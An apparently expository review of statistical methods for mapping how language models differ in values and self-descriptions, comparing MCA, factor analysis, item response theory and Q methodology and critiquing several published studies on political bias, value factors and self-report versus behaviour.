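A factor can fit the data well and still be mislabeled. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes "factorial collapse", in which training that makes models agreeable inflates the correlations between questions. A questionnaire about several traits then yields one general factor and a misleadingly high Cronbach's alpha. The same agreeableness would produce a large first axis in MCA, so switching methods would not reveal the problem.

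### Measurement invariance

Factor scores are comparable between two groups only if the questions have measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same position on the trait have the same probability of each answer, whichever group they belong to. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. Suppose open-weight and closed models favour long prison sentences equally, but the closed models answer "neither" whenever a question mentions crime. Measurement invariance then fails, and the closed models' lower scores would not mean that they are more lenient.

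Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with the personality statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36% of its variance. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only 6%. The comparison is weak because the human loading describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 loading describes differences between runs of one model. The runs also varied so little that the researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements. A proper test would compare many models with many people.

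Sühr and colleagues add that invariance may not hold even between models, since developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. MCA can produce a map without invariance, but anyone who infers similar values from neighbouring points assumes something close to it. With enough models in each group, a researcher can run a separate MCA for each group and compare the category coordinates.

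### Modelling the probability of each answer

Item response theory starts from the probability of an answer instead of the correlations between questions. For a yes-or-no question, the two-parameter logistic model is

P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the respondent's position on the trait. At θ = b, yes and no are equally likely, and a determines how quickly the probability changes around that point. The graded response model extends this to ordered scales. Okada and colleagues used it for their ordinary ratings. For their pairs of statements, they used a related model in which the answer depends on the difference between the two statements' appeal. They could therefore estimate the same traits from two answer formats, which is difficult in MCA.

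MCA is itself an approximation to a model of this kind, as Fithian and Josse (2016), in *Multiple Correspondence Analysis & the Multilogit Bilinear Model*, prove. In their model, the probability that a respondent gives answer c is proportional to

exp(β + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …)

where β reflects how popular the answer is, and the u and v are the positions of the respondent and the answer on each dimension. Fitting the model normally takes many small steps. If the first step starts from the assumption that all respondents have the same probabilities, its result is the MCA solution. MCA should therefore work well when the questions are weakly related and less well when they are strongly related.

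Fithian and Josse's simulations mostly confirm this. With 50 respondents, 20 questions and two weak dimensions, the typical error in the estimated probabilities was 0.035 for MCA and 0.044 for the full model. With 300 respondents, 100 questions and two strong dimensions, it was 0.042 for MCA and 0.004 for the full model. In one case with a strong first dimension, MCA's second axis showed only an arch, and the true second dimension appeared on the third axis. They still think MCA plots will often lead to the same interpretation as the full model.

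A table of 40 language models is closer in size to the small simulation, where the full model fits too much of the noise. A penalty on large parameters can correct this. In another small simulation, with six weak dimensions, the penalty reduced the full model's error from 0.115 to 0.028, compared with 0.071 for MCA. A full model fitted to a few dozen language models should therefore include a penalty.

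### An item response study of political bias

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) used item response theory to separate political opinions from refusals. The team fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of both ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model. These four models and the two originals responded in free text to 105 statements about economic and social issues, 105 times each. Another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". A two-parameter model then scored each run for refusal, and a model for ordered answers placed the remaining responses on a left-right scale.

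The original ChatGPT avoided taking a position in 93% of its responses and the original Llama in 55%, compared with 0.4% to 13% for the fine-tuned versions. When the original models did take a position, they scored between their left-leaning and right-leaning versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models often avoid political questions rather than express a bias.

The refusal rates support this for these two old models, but the evidence on opinions is weaker because ChatGPT's left-right score depends on the 7% of responses in which it took a position. The sample is also smaller than it appears, since the team applied a rule of thumb of five respondents per statement by counting 630 runs as respondents, but the runs came from only six models. The scale therefore mainly describes the contrast that the team trained into those models. It may measure well how far a new model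 leans left or right in the American sense, but it can't show that this is the main difference between models in general. An MCA of the same 630 rows would have the same limitation.

### Where the results part

The methods differ most when answers have no natural order. Suppose a question asks whether families, the state or private companies should care for old people. Both MCA and the model of Fithian and Josse can use these answers directly, but ordinary factor analysis cannot, because coding them as 1, 2 and 3 would be meaningless.

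Even when answers are ordered, scoring them 1 to 5 assumes equal steps between them. For two of the science statements in Greenacre's West German survey, this scoring gives a correlation of 0.378. The scoring that maximizes the correlation raises it to 0.411 and gives the five answers to the first statement the values 1, 1.49, 1.82, 3.40 and 5. The two kinds of agreement and the neutral answer are close together, and most of the scale lies between neutral and strong disagreement. PCA on the original numbers would miss this uneven spacing, though the loss here is small.

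Factor analysis has more trouble with curved relations. Language models that favor much longer prison sentences and those that favor much shorter ones should both reject the statement "Prison sentences are about right". Its correlation with a lenient-to-harsh factor would be close to zero, so factor analysis would treat it as almost pure error. Unfolding models, a kind of item response model, are designed for such statements. They assume that agreement is highest near a certain position and falls on both sides. But *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) points out that the usual version fails when both extremes strongly agree, as they might with "Prison sentences need to change". The result therefore depends on the statement's wording. MCA can represent both statements because each answer has its own position, but it may need a second axis.

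Rare answers can also make one trait look like two. Suppose 20 of 40 models agree with a mild statement, and four of those 20 also agree with a stronger version. The answers fit a single trait perfectly, but the ordinary correlation is only 0.33 because the two statements differ so much in popularity. PCA and MCA may then produce an extra axis that separates popular answers from unpopular ones. Item response models avoid this by giving each statement its own b. The tetrachoric correlation in this example is 1, but one model that agreed only with the strong statement would lower it considerably.

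Refusals don't fit on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", so factor analysis and most item response models treat them as missing data. This is harmless only if refusing is unrelated to what the language model would otherwise have answered. MCA can treat refusal as a separate category with its own position, but refusals may then dominate the first axis.

### Atkinson's case for categorical principal component analysis

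Categorical principal component analysis (CatPCA), the remedy for arches mentioned earlier, is a compromise between PCA and MCA. Like MCA, it derives the numerical values of the answers from the data, but it can also constrain them to keep their order along a straight line.

Atkinson argues for it using eight questions about political attitudes from a 2016 British survey, which Lindell and Ibrahim had already analysed with MCA. Their first axis ran from the liberal left to the authoritarian right, and their second separated strong opinions from moderate ones. They concluded that social class mattered little. In Atkinson's replication, the first three axes accounted for 68%, 23% and 4% of the variance after Benzécri's correction. Merging the answers into three categories raised the first axis's share to 84%, and the arch remained.

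CatPCA gave three axes, which explained 27%, 15% and 13% of the variance. The first was the same as in the MCA. The second separated people who were economically right-wing but favoured immigration from people who were economically left-wing but opposed it. Income was clearly related to the second axis but hardly at all to the first. Atkinson concludes that class matters in more than one way, and recommends using CatPCA to complement MCA when an arch persists.

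A defender of MCA could reply that its third axis already separated liberal, pro-European people from economic egalitarians, much as the true second dimension appeared on the third axis in Fithian and Josse's simulation. Lindell and Ibrahim had set their third axis aside, and a permutation test would have been a better reason to keep or drop it than its 4% share of the variation. Part of the new result on class also comes from classifying occupations differently, which strengthened the relationship even on the MCA map. Finally, MCA can test whether answers keep their order instead of assuming it.

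The defender seems right that the MCA contained more than Lindell and Ibrahim reported. The relationships Atkinson found with class are also modest, since education accounts for 6% and 5% of the variance on the first two CatPCA axes, and income for 1% and 4%. But Atkinson's practical advice is sound for language models, because the questionnaires they are given consist mostly of ordered scales. Refusals have no place in that order, so they would have to be treated as missing or made into a separate yes-or-no variable.

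### Factoring respondents instead of questions

Q methodology applies factor analysis to the correlations between respondents instead of between statements. Each factor is then a viewpoint that several respondents share. Respondents usually sort the statements into columns of fixed size, from most to least important, so they can't agree with everything or give only extreme answers.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 140 moral statements to 35 people from 22 countries and to 12 models from four families. The people sorted the statements into nine columns, with eight statements in each end column and 28 in the middle one. Each model ranked all 140 statements ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 240 rankings, and a fixed rule converted the ranks into the same columns. The human sorts produced three factors, named Empathic Protection (representing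 22 people), Civic Decency (eight) and Liberty & Accountability (five). These factors hardly changed when any one person was left out.

The team ran a separate PCA on the ten rankings from each model at each temperature, rather than factoring the models together. They then compared the resulting positions of the statements with their positions on the human factors. After a Procrustes rotation, the highest correlation was 0.37. This doesn't show that models organise values differently from people, because the human positions describe viewpoints that separate people, while a model's positions describe how its rankings vary when it repeats the task. Two Qwen models gave ten identical rankings at each temperature, so PCA could not produce positions for them.

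Comparing average rankings is more direct. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the best match, which had a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. However, paraphrasing the prompt changed GPT-5.1's average ranking so much that it correlated with the original at only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at the higher temperature. Ranking 140 statements in one reply may be a poor way to measure a model's priorities. The identical Qwen rankings could reflect the order in which the prompt listed the statements, which would be easy to check.

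A Q analysis of the models themselves would correlate their average rankings with one another. Its first factor would often describe what the models agree on, whereas MCA removes the average answer and describes only their differences. Suppose that, in each of 12 models' rankings, half the variance comes from a shared order and half from unrelated deviations. Any two models then have a correlation of 0.5, and the first factor, extracted as a principal component, accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.5)/12, or 54%, of the variance. An MCA-style analysis would remove the shared order and leave only noise.

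### Running the methods on one table

Suppose 40 models have answered 60 agree-or-disagree statements 20 times each. A researcher could compare the methods as follows:

1. Run MCA on the fuzzy-coded table, once with refusals and once without them, and keep the axes that pass the shuffling test.
2. Score the answers from −1 for "disagree" to 1 for "agree", average each model's runs without the refusals, and run PCA on the standardised averages.
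3. Average the statements within each theme, after reversing those worded the other way, and fit a factor model to the theme scores. Eight themes have only 28 correlations, which 40 models can estimate roughly.
4. Fit a penalised version of Fithian and Josse's model, and choose the number of dimensions by how well it predicts answers left out of the fitting.
5. Correlate the models across the statements, as in Q methodology.
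6. If the MCA shows an arch, run CatPCA on each model's most common answers.

The researcher can then scale every axis to the same variance and use the RV coefficient to compare the models' positions across the six methods. Differences in percentages, signs or rotation are expected and mean little. If the positions agree, the map doesn't depend on how the researcher spaced the answers or treated error. But the six results aren't independent confirmations, because every method uses the same answers, and a habit such as agreeing with everything could affect them all.

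Some disagreements are informative:

| Disagreement | Likely reason | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| An MCA axis disappears without refusals | Models differ in how often they refuse | Which topics they refuse |
| An MCA axis is missing from PCA and CatPCA | An arch, or a habit of giving extreme answers | Where the middle answers lie |
| A PCA axis has no matching factor | One question or theme is unrelated to the rest | Contributions by question |
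| MCA needs two axes where Fithian and Josse's model needs one | A strong first dimension, or statements of very different popularity | Whether axis 2 follows from axis 1 |
| The first Q factor matches no MCA axis | The models share most of their priorities | The nearly unanimous statements |

If the methods still place individual models differently after these checks, the data from 40 models and 60 statements probably contain too little information to locate those models. Collecting more data would then help more than choosing the method that gives the clearest picture.

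## What studies have found about the dimensions on which models differ

We have no multiple correspondence analysis of many models' answers to value questions, so what we know about the dimensions on which models differ comes from related studies. Some map the people a single model imitates, some derive axes from many models by other methods, and others place models on axes taken from human surveys.

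### One model imitating 2,012 people

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* uses MCA, but every row in its simulated tables is GPT-5.4 playing a person. The team gave the model 14 facts, such as age, religion and job, about each of 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. GPT-5.4 then answered eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are justifiable. It did this 30 times per person in a slow mode, where it saw one question or a small block at a time, and 30 times in a fast mode, where it saw the whole questionnaire at once.

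The simulated averages were moderately accurate, missing the human ones by about 0.4 standard deviations in both modes. The simulated answers varied much too little, with standard deviations that averaged less than a quarter of the human ones. The team then ran a separate MCA for each theme and each source of answers, kept two axes, and fitted the simulated maps onto the human maps with Procrustes analysis. The mismatch, m², was 0.61 in the slow mode and 0.47 in the fast mode on immigration, and 0.74 and 0.76 on ethics. Resampling the human respondents gave an m² of at most 0.0004, so sampling error can't explain the mismatch.

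The published contributions show that the first axis on immigration is about much the same thing for people and for the simulations. Among people, the questions on crime, terrorism, unemployment and social conflict contribute 75% of axis 1. In the simulations, the questions on crime, terrorism and unemployment contribute 75% in the slow mode and 97% in the fast mode. The question on social conflict has only one category left in the simulations and contributes nothing.

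On ethics, the second human axis separates people who would sometimes justify theft, bribery or tax evasion from people who accept abortion or divorce. GPT-5.4 hardly ever justified theft or bribery on anyone's behalf. In both modes, 11 of the 19 ethical questions had a single category, so this axis could not appear. The human axis may be unreliable, though, because only about 1.3% of people fell into the more accepting category on theft, and some of them may have answered carelessly.

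The m² figures for ethics also seem too high, because the Procrustes fit gave every category the same weight, however rare. According to the published coordinates and squared cosines, only about nine of the 60,360 fast simulations fell into the more accepting category on prostitution. That category lies at 57 on axis 2 and accounts for about 95% of the spread of the points in the fit. Refitting the published coordinates without it lowers m² from 0.76 to about 0.59 in the fast mode, and from 0.74 to about 0.43 in the slow mode. The simulated maps are still clearly wrong, but less so than the published figures suggest. Weighting categories by mass, or leaving out the rarest ones, would keep a rare category from dominating such comparisons.

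A map like this describes how Singaporeans differ according to GPT-5.4. The table has only one model, so the map can't show how models differ, but it shows that a model can get the averages roughly right and still get the relationships between answers wrong.

Libovický (2026) found the same combination in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. Four models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey many times. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, once across a model's runs and once across the people of a country, and called the distance between the two tables of correlations the self-correlation distance.

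When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as Western countries' averages are to one another. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were also more strongly correlated than people's.

Libovický concludes that models' answers follow overly rigid patterns. Most of the results fit this conclusion, but Llama 3's answers had weaker correlations than people's when it answered with bare numbers. Each run put the whole questionnaire into one conversation, which may account for some of the rigidity.

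### A dominant component across 50 models

Plisiecki and colleagues provide the best evidence that models differ along only a few dimensions. In their analysis of 45 questionnaire scores from 50 models, the first component accounts for 47.1% of the variance between models, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. If the scores had been unrelated, the first component would have accounted for only about 8% by chance.

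They calculated these percentages in two stages. For each questionnaire, they first looked for the main dimension in its answers, using factor analysis if the models with complete answers outnumbered the questions and PCA otherwise. They gave each model one score per questionnaire, a weighted sum of its answers in which the questions most closely tied to that dimension counted most. In the second stage, they ran a PCA on the resulting table, which had 50 rows and 45 columns. Using one score per questionnaire keeps a personality questionnaire with 100 questions from outweighing a life-satisfaction scale with five.

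The disadvantage is that the first stage keeps only one dimension per questionnaire, and combining answers averages out much of what is specific to each question. Both effects raise the final percentage. Suppose 100 questions are divided equally among ten questionnaires, and every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.2. The first component of a PCA of the 100 questions explains (1 + 99 × 0.2)/100, or 21%, of the variance. If we average each questionnaire first, the ten averages have a correlation of 20/28, or 0.71, with one another, and the first component explains (1 + 9 × 0.71)/10, or 74%, of their variance, even though the answers are the same. The 47.1% figure therefore describes questionnaire summaries, and the component probably explains much less of the variance in single answers.

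Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension" because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. To test this, they asked the models to answer as a typical human. The models then disagreed less, with the typical variance falling by about 61%. Disagreement fell especially on questions about things such as picturing a scene or hearing an inner voice, although questions about persistence and curiosity were also among those with the largest drops. A score that gave more weight to the questions with the largest drops correlated with the component at 0.86. Some correlation is to be expected because both scores use the same answers.

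Three psychology students also rated 300 of the questions without seeing any model's answers. Agreeing with questions about inner life tended to go with one end of the component (a correlation of 0.23), and agreeing with questions where agreement makes a good impression tended to go with the other (−0.39). In a regression that included all six ratings, social desirability still had the larger effect. The six ratings together explained only 22% of the differences between questions, so "claims of inner experience" seems too confident a name for the whole component.

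Part of the unexplained variation may come from answer scales that run in opposite directions. Seven of the ten questions with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire whose answers normally run from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the models answered on that scale, a negative correlation means agreement. "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" would then belong at the same end of the dimension as "my emotions feel overwhelming", which makes more sense than placing them at opposite ends. Mixing questions scored in opposite directions would also weaken the link with the students' ratings.

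Agreement bias could also explain the component. None of the six ratings covers it, and Meyer and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the differences between models on a personality questionnaire. One of the 45 questionnaires asks about "gavagai", a word with no meaning. If scores on that questionnaire correlate strongly with the component, the component at least partly reflects an answering habit.

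Models from the same developer can score very differently on this component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.3, the lowest of all 50 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5. The standard deviation of the scores is about 4.6, so the models in each pair are more than 2.5 standard deviations apart. In both pairs the more capable model is closer to the socially desirable end, but two pairs are too few to show a trend. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that this spread is a reason to doubt that developers aim for a particular position on the component.

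The biggest limitation for building a value space is the choice of questionnaires. Only 11 of the 45 are listed under values and attitudes, and even one of those is about talking to oneself. The questionnaires the paper names as most closely tied to the component cover empathy, mindfulness, emotion regulation and personality. A PCA of the value questionnaires alone might look quite different. A different result would fit the scores from Sakhawat and colleagues, in which a model's position on one political trait did little to predict its position on another.

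A smaller problem is that models got the average score for any question they skipped, which hides refusals. For a questionnaire about coping with stress, only two models had usable scores, and the other 48 got a zero.

Changing how the questions are framed can also reorder the models, even when the first component remains large. In a third version of the experiment, the models answered as themselves, using whatever in their own processing best matched the human experience. The first component was again large, at 41.3%. But the models' order on the score that emphasised the questions with the largest drops in disagreement correlated at only 0.48 with their order under the neutral prompt.

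### Five factors from 693 prompted models

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tried to find the values of models without using a human questionnaire. They collected 123 values, such as equity, boldness and punctuality, from texts that models had written. Then they wrote one request for advice to bring out each value and gave all 123 requests to 33 models. Another language model judged which values each reply supported or opposed. A PCA of the results gave five factors:

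| Factor | Values it combines | Number of values | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 43 | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 24 | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 15 | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 6 | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 4 | 0.72 |

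Alpha, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence that the factors are reliable, rises with the number of values in a factor. Social responsibility's alpha of 0.96 for 43 values implies an average correlation of only about 0.34, while rationality's 0.72 for four values implies about 0.39. The values in the rationality factor are therefore at least as closely correlated, despite its lower alpha.

It is unclear how much of this structure came from the prompts, which is the more serious concern. The PCA had 693 rows because each of the 33 models answered under 21 system prompts. One was the usual "You are a helpful assistant". The other 20 told the model what to desire, for instance "obeying all rules and laws" or "having an exciting life". Most of these prompts came from a refined list of Schwartz's values.

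As with persona rows, the factors may mostly describe the prompts. Even 33 identical models that followed their prompts could produce a factor that contrasts risk-taking with safety and conformity, as the second factor does. Ye and colleagues used the prompts to cover a wide range of values, and they note that public applications often give models a role. That is a good reason to study prompted models, but the five factors can't be read as the dimensions on which models differ.

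The published results don't divide the variance between models and prompts, but the design makes this easy. Every model got the same 21 prompts, so one could subtract each prompt's average over the 33 models from its rows and repeat the PCA. This would remove any effect that a prompt has on all models alike. One could also keep only the 33 rows with the default prompt. If the same five factors appeared in either analysis, there would be much stronger evidence that they reflect differences between models.

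The factors also fit the data poorly in absolute terms. The CFI, which should be at least 0.90 by the usual rule of thumb, was 0.68. Schwartz's theory had a lower CFI, at 0.56 with four broad values and 0.23 with ten narrower ones. But it had a better RMSEA, where lower is better, at 0.10 to 0.11 compared with 0.12 for the five factors.

### Judgements of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists, writers and other public figures, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated how positive the description was about the person, on a five-point scale. Asking for descriptions is closer to how people use chatbots than asking for opinions in a questionnaire. But because each model rated its own text, two models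 could write equally favourable descriptions and still get different scores.

The team labelled the figures with 61 tags, such as supporting or opposing the European Union. They averaged the scores of all figures with the same tag for each combination of model and language, then ran a PCA on these averages. The first component accounts for 54.7% of the variance, and they describe it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounts for 11.3% and runs from criticism of China to support for free markets and a world with several centres of power.

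A model's position on the first component depended heavily on the language it answered in. Answers in English, French and Spanish were mostly on the progressive side, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were on the opposite side. The two Arabic-oriented models, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative end. Some of the 54.7% therefore comes from the same model answering differently in different languages. Repeating the PCA on answers in a single language would show how much.

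The tags also make a large first component more likely. Each average covers many figures, which removes most of the random variation, as the questionnaire scores did in the study of 50 models. One figure can also have several tags. If a model is unusually positive about a well-known human-rights activist, its averages for human rights, equality and minority groups may all go up. These tags would then correlate partly because they share figures. A stricter test would use different figures for each tag.

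The study also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. A value questionnaire for a general population could easily miss these differences, because it would probably contain no questions about any of these people.

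### Models on human axes

Other researchers place models on the map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed for countries. Yan Tao and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. With ordinary prompts, the models formed a tight group near Western countries. Telling a model to answer as someone from a given country could move it closer to that country. The Economist's map of 25 models uses the same two axes.

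Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used occupations instead of nationalities. They had five open-weight models answer ten survey questions as a person in each of 234 occupations, such as "an average human being working as an accountant". The answers for most occupations stayed in the Western part of the map. They shifted towards secular values for accounting, insurance and cybersecurity, and towards traditional values for pastors and other religious leaders. Answers for police and military officers scored lower on self-expression than most.

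These results describe the models' stereotypes of occupations. Eren and colleagues assigned each occupation to the nearest group of countries, and accountants ended up closest to the "Confucian" group because their ten answers combined to a pair of numbers close to that group's. This doesn't imply that the models associate accountants with Confucianism.

The arithmetic shows what such a map can and can't reveal. First, the researcher runs a PCA on the human answers to the ten questions and rotates the first two axes with varimax. This gives every question a weight w on each axis. A model's position is then

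position = the sum of w × (model's answer − human average)/human standard deviation

over the ten questions, apart from a fixed change of scale. The models' answers have no influence on the weights. Ten answers become two numbers, so two models can differ in eight other independent ways without any change in their positions. Suppose two questions have equal weights on both axes, and one model is a standard deviation higher than another on the first question and a standard deviation lower on the second. If their other answers are the same, the two models land on exactly the same point.

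Using these weights also assumes that models' answers go together the way people's do. Happiness, trust in others, signing petitions and accepting homosexuality all help determine a person's position between survival and self-expression, because these answers tend to go together in human surveys. If they don't go together in models, a model that gives opposite extreme answers to different questions can get the same middling score as a person who gives moderate answers throughout.

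Placing models on a human-derived axis also doesn't show how important that axis is for the differences between them. A researcher can measure this by standardising the models' answers to the ten questions and calculating what share of the total variance between models lies in the plane of the human map. For ten questions, a plane chosen at random would contain 20% on average. If the human plane contains 60%, it summarises well how the models differ on these questions, but if it contains 15%, a map drawn from the models' own answers is likely to show something new. Nobody appears to have published this figure for the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

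Axes computed from human responses are useful for comparing models with people, but a researcher could also compute the axes from the models' responses and add human respondents as supplementary points. If the people all landed near the centre, they would differ little from one another on the dimensions that most separate the models.

### Comparing the axes

The table lists the studies that report axes or use existing ones. For the simulated Singaporeans, the shares of variance are raw percentages calculated from the published squared cosines.

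| Study | Rows | Questions | Method | First axis | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* | 60,360 simulations by one model in each mode | 8 on immigration, 19 on ethics | MCA | Harms of immigration; acceptance of premarital sex, homosexuality and euthanasia | 32–33%; 42–44% |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models | 45 questionnaires | PCA of one score per questionnaire | Claims of inner experience against socially desirable answers | 47.1% |
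| Ye and colleagues | 33 models with 21 prompts each | 123 requests for advice | PCA of values found in the replies | Social responsibility | None given |
| Buyl and colleagues | 19 models in up to six languages | Descriptions of 3,991 public figures | PCA of averages for 61 tags | Progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism | 54.7% |
| Eren and colleagues | 5 models in 234 occupations | 10 survey questions | Projection onto human axes | Survival to self-expression | Does not apply |

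The percentages in the last column can't be compared directly, so they don't show that political judgements are more one-dimensional than personality, or that models have a simpler structure than simulated people. In two of the studies, the percentages describe averages or summaries, and in the example with 100 questions, that step alone raised the share from 21% to 74%. The studies also differ in what their rows represent. A share of 54.7% among combinations of model and language is a poor guide to the share among models, because adding a seventh language or dropping Arabic could change it even if every model kept its answers.

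Questions on which all rows agree can also push the percentage up. The first ethical axis has about 28% of the variance for the real Singaporeans and 42–44% for the simulated ones. In the simulations, however, everyone gives the same answer to 11 of the 19 questions. Those questions contribute no variance, so the percentage refers only to the other eight. With many respondents and unrelated yes-or-no questions, each axis would have about 12.5% of the variance for eight questions and 5.3% for 19. The higher percentage is therefore not by itself evidence of stronger structure in the simulations.

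The first axes also differ in subject, as expected from such different questions, but both may partly reflect social desirability. The values in the social responsibility factor, such as empathy and teamwork, are ones most people would want an assistant to show, and social desirability is the strongest known correlate of the component across 50 models. Nobody has tested whether the same models would rank in the same order on both. A test would require one set of models to answer both kinds of question, without personas and in a single language.

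## Whether questionnaire answers match what models do

The tests so far all compare questionnaire answers with other answers. A map could pass all of them and still not help predict what a model does when someone asks it about a family quarrel or a business plan. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to observe the models' behavior separately and compare it with their answers.

### Twenty-five models describe themselves

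*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares questionnaire answers with behaviour in models from 17 developers. Earlier attempts used human personality questionnaires, so a mismatch might only have meant that human traits describe models badly. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about behaviour that varies between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding detail nobody asked for. Of these, 240 are statements that a model rates on a five-point scale, and 60 are scenarios with four possible responses. Every model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

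Factor analysis of the statements gave five factors, and 100 of the 240 statements clearly belonged to one of them. The questionnaire is excellent by the usual standards. Cronbach's alpha is at least 0.930 for every factor, and when Contreras analysed runs 1–15 and runs 16–30 separately, the congruence of the loadings was at least 0.957. But both halves contain the same models and statements, so this congruence mainly shows that each model answers consistently from run to run. In a harder test, which left out one developer at a time, all five factors kept a congruence of at least 0.90 in 13 of the 17 repetitions, but the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

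To observe how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor. In one, the user asks for restaurant recommendations in a way that invites an opinion but doesn't require one. Each model answered every request five times, which gave 2,500 responses. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on all five factors, but none rated models from its own company. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the responses.

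| Factor | A model with a high score | Self-report and human ratings | Human and judge ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
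| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The correlation between self-report and human ratings averages only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The human ratings do contain information about the models, since their correlation with the judges' ratings averages 0.51.

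Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the highest value the measurements' reliability allows. But self-reported verbosity was only weakly correlated with word count (0.12). The self-reports seem to reflect whether a reply feels padded more than how long it is.

### Why reliability did not bring validity

The correlation between two measures can't normally exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. High reliability therefore allows for high validity but doesn't guarantee it. A model that always describes itself as cautious gets a perfectly reliable score for caution, whether or not it is cautious with users. Contreras suggests that developers' training gives models a coherent way of describing themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. The responsiveness factor fits this explanation, because it combines statements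 from 11 of the questionnaire's 12 themes into a broad picture of a good assistant.

With a sample of 25 models, some of these results are inconclusive. The ceiling for deference is about 0.55, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only about 0.27, and a study of this size would have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding it significant. The result for guardedness is firmer because its ceiling is 0.78 and its interval ends at 0.16, so the true correlation is unlikely to be much above 0.2. For verbosity, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras calculates that detecting a correlation of 0.40 with 80% power would take about 50 models. The 20 requests may also have given models too few chances to show the behaviour being measured.

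Across models, scores from the statements and the scenarios on the same theme had an average correlation of −0.067, so the two formats ranked the models in practically unrelated orders. Each theme had 20 statements but only five scenarios, which makes the scenario scores rougher and weakens the correlation. This alone should not bring it to zero, though. Contreras used only the statements to predict conduct. Future work could test whether the scenarios predict it better, since they are closer to a real request.

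The gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour may be smaller for values than for self-descriptions. To respond to a statement such as "I tend to express agreement", a model needs some knowledge of its own behaviour. It doesn't need this to answer whether it is wrong to kill animals for food. A model could therefore be wrong about how often it refuses and still give advice about meat that fits its questionnaire answers. Showing that the gap is smaller for values would require data on how models behave, which a high congruence coefficient can't replace.

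### Mapping conduct directly

Another option is to skip the questionnaire and build the map from what models write to users. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) does this for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The team took the 3,307 values from *Values in the Wild* and grouped them by hand into 339. It then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, divided equally between the three models and 20 languages. A Claude model labelled each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, the team derived four axes:

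- deference to what the user wants, against caution about risk and harm
- warmth against rigour
- depth against brevity
- candour about uncertainty, against execution, meaning a polished and confident result

Together the four axes account for 15% of the variation. If all 339 values were unrelated and had equal weight, four axes would account for only 4/339, or 1.2%. The axes' names suggest more opposition than there is. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, notes that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution.

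Anthropic gives each model's average position in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations:

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference (−) to caution (+) | −0.14 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Warmth (−) to rigour (+) | −0.17 | 0.10 | about 0.07 |
| Brevity (−) to depth (+) | −0.14 | −0.08 | 0.23 |

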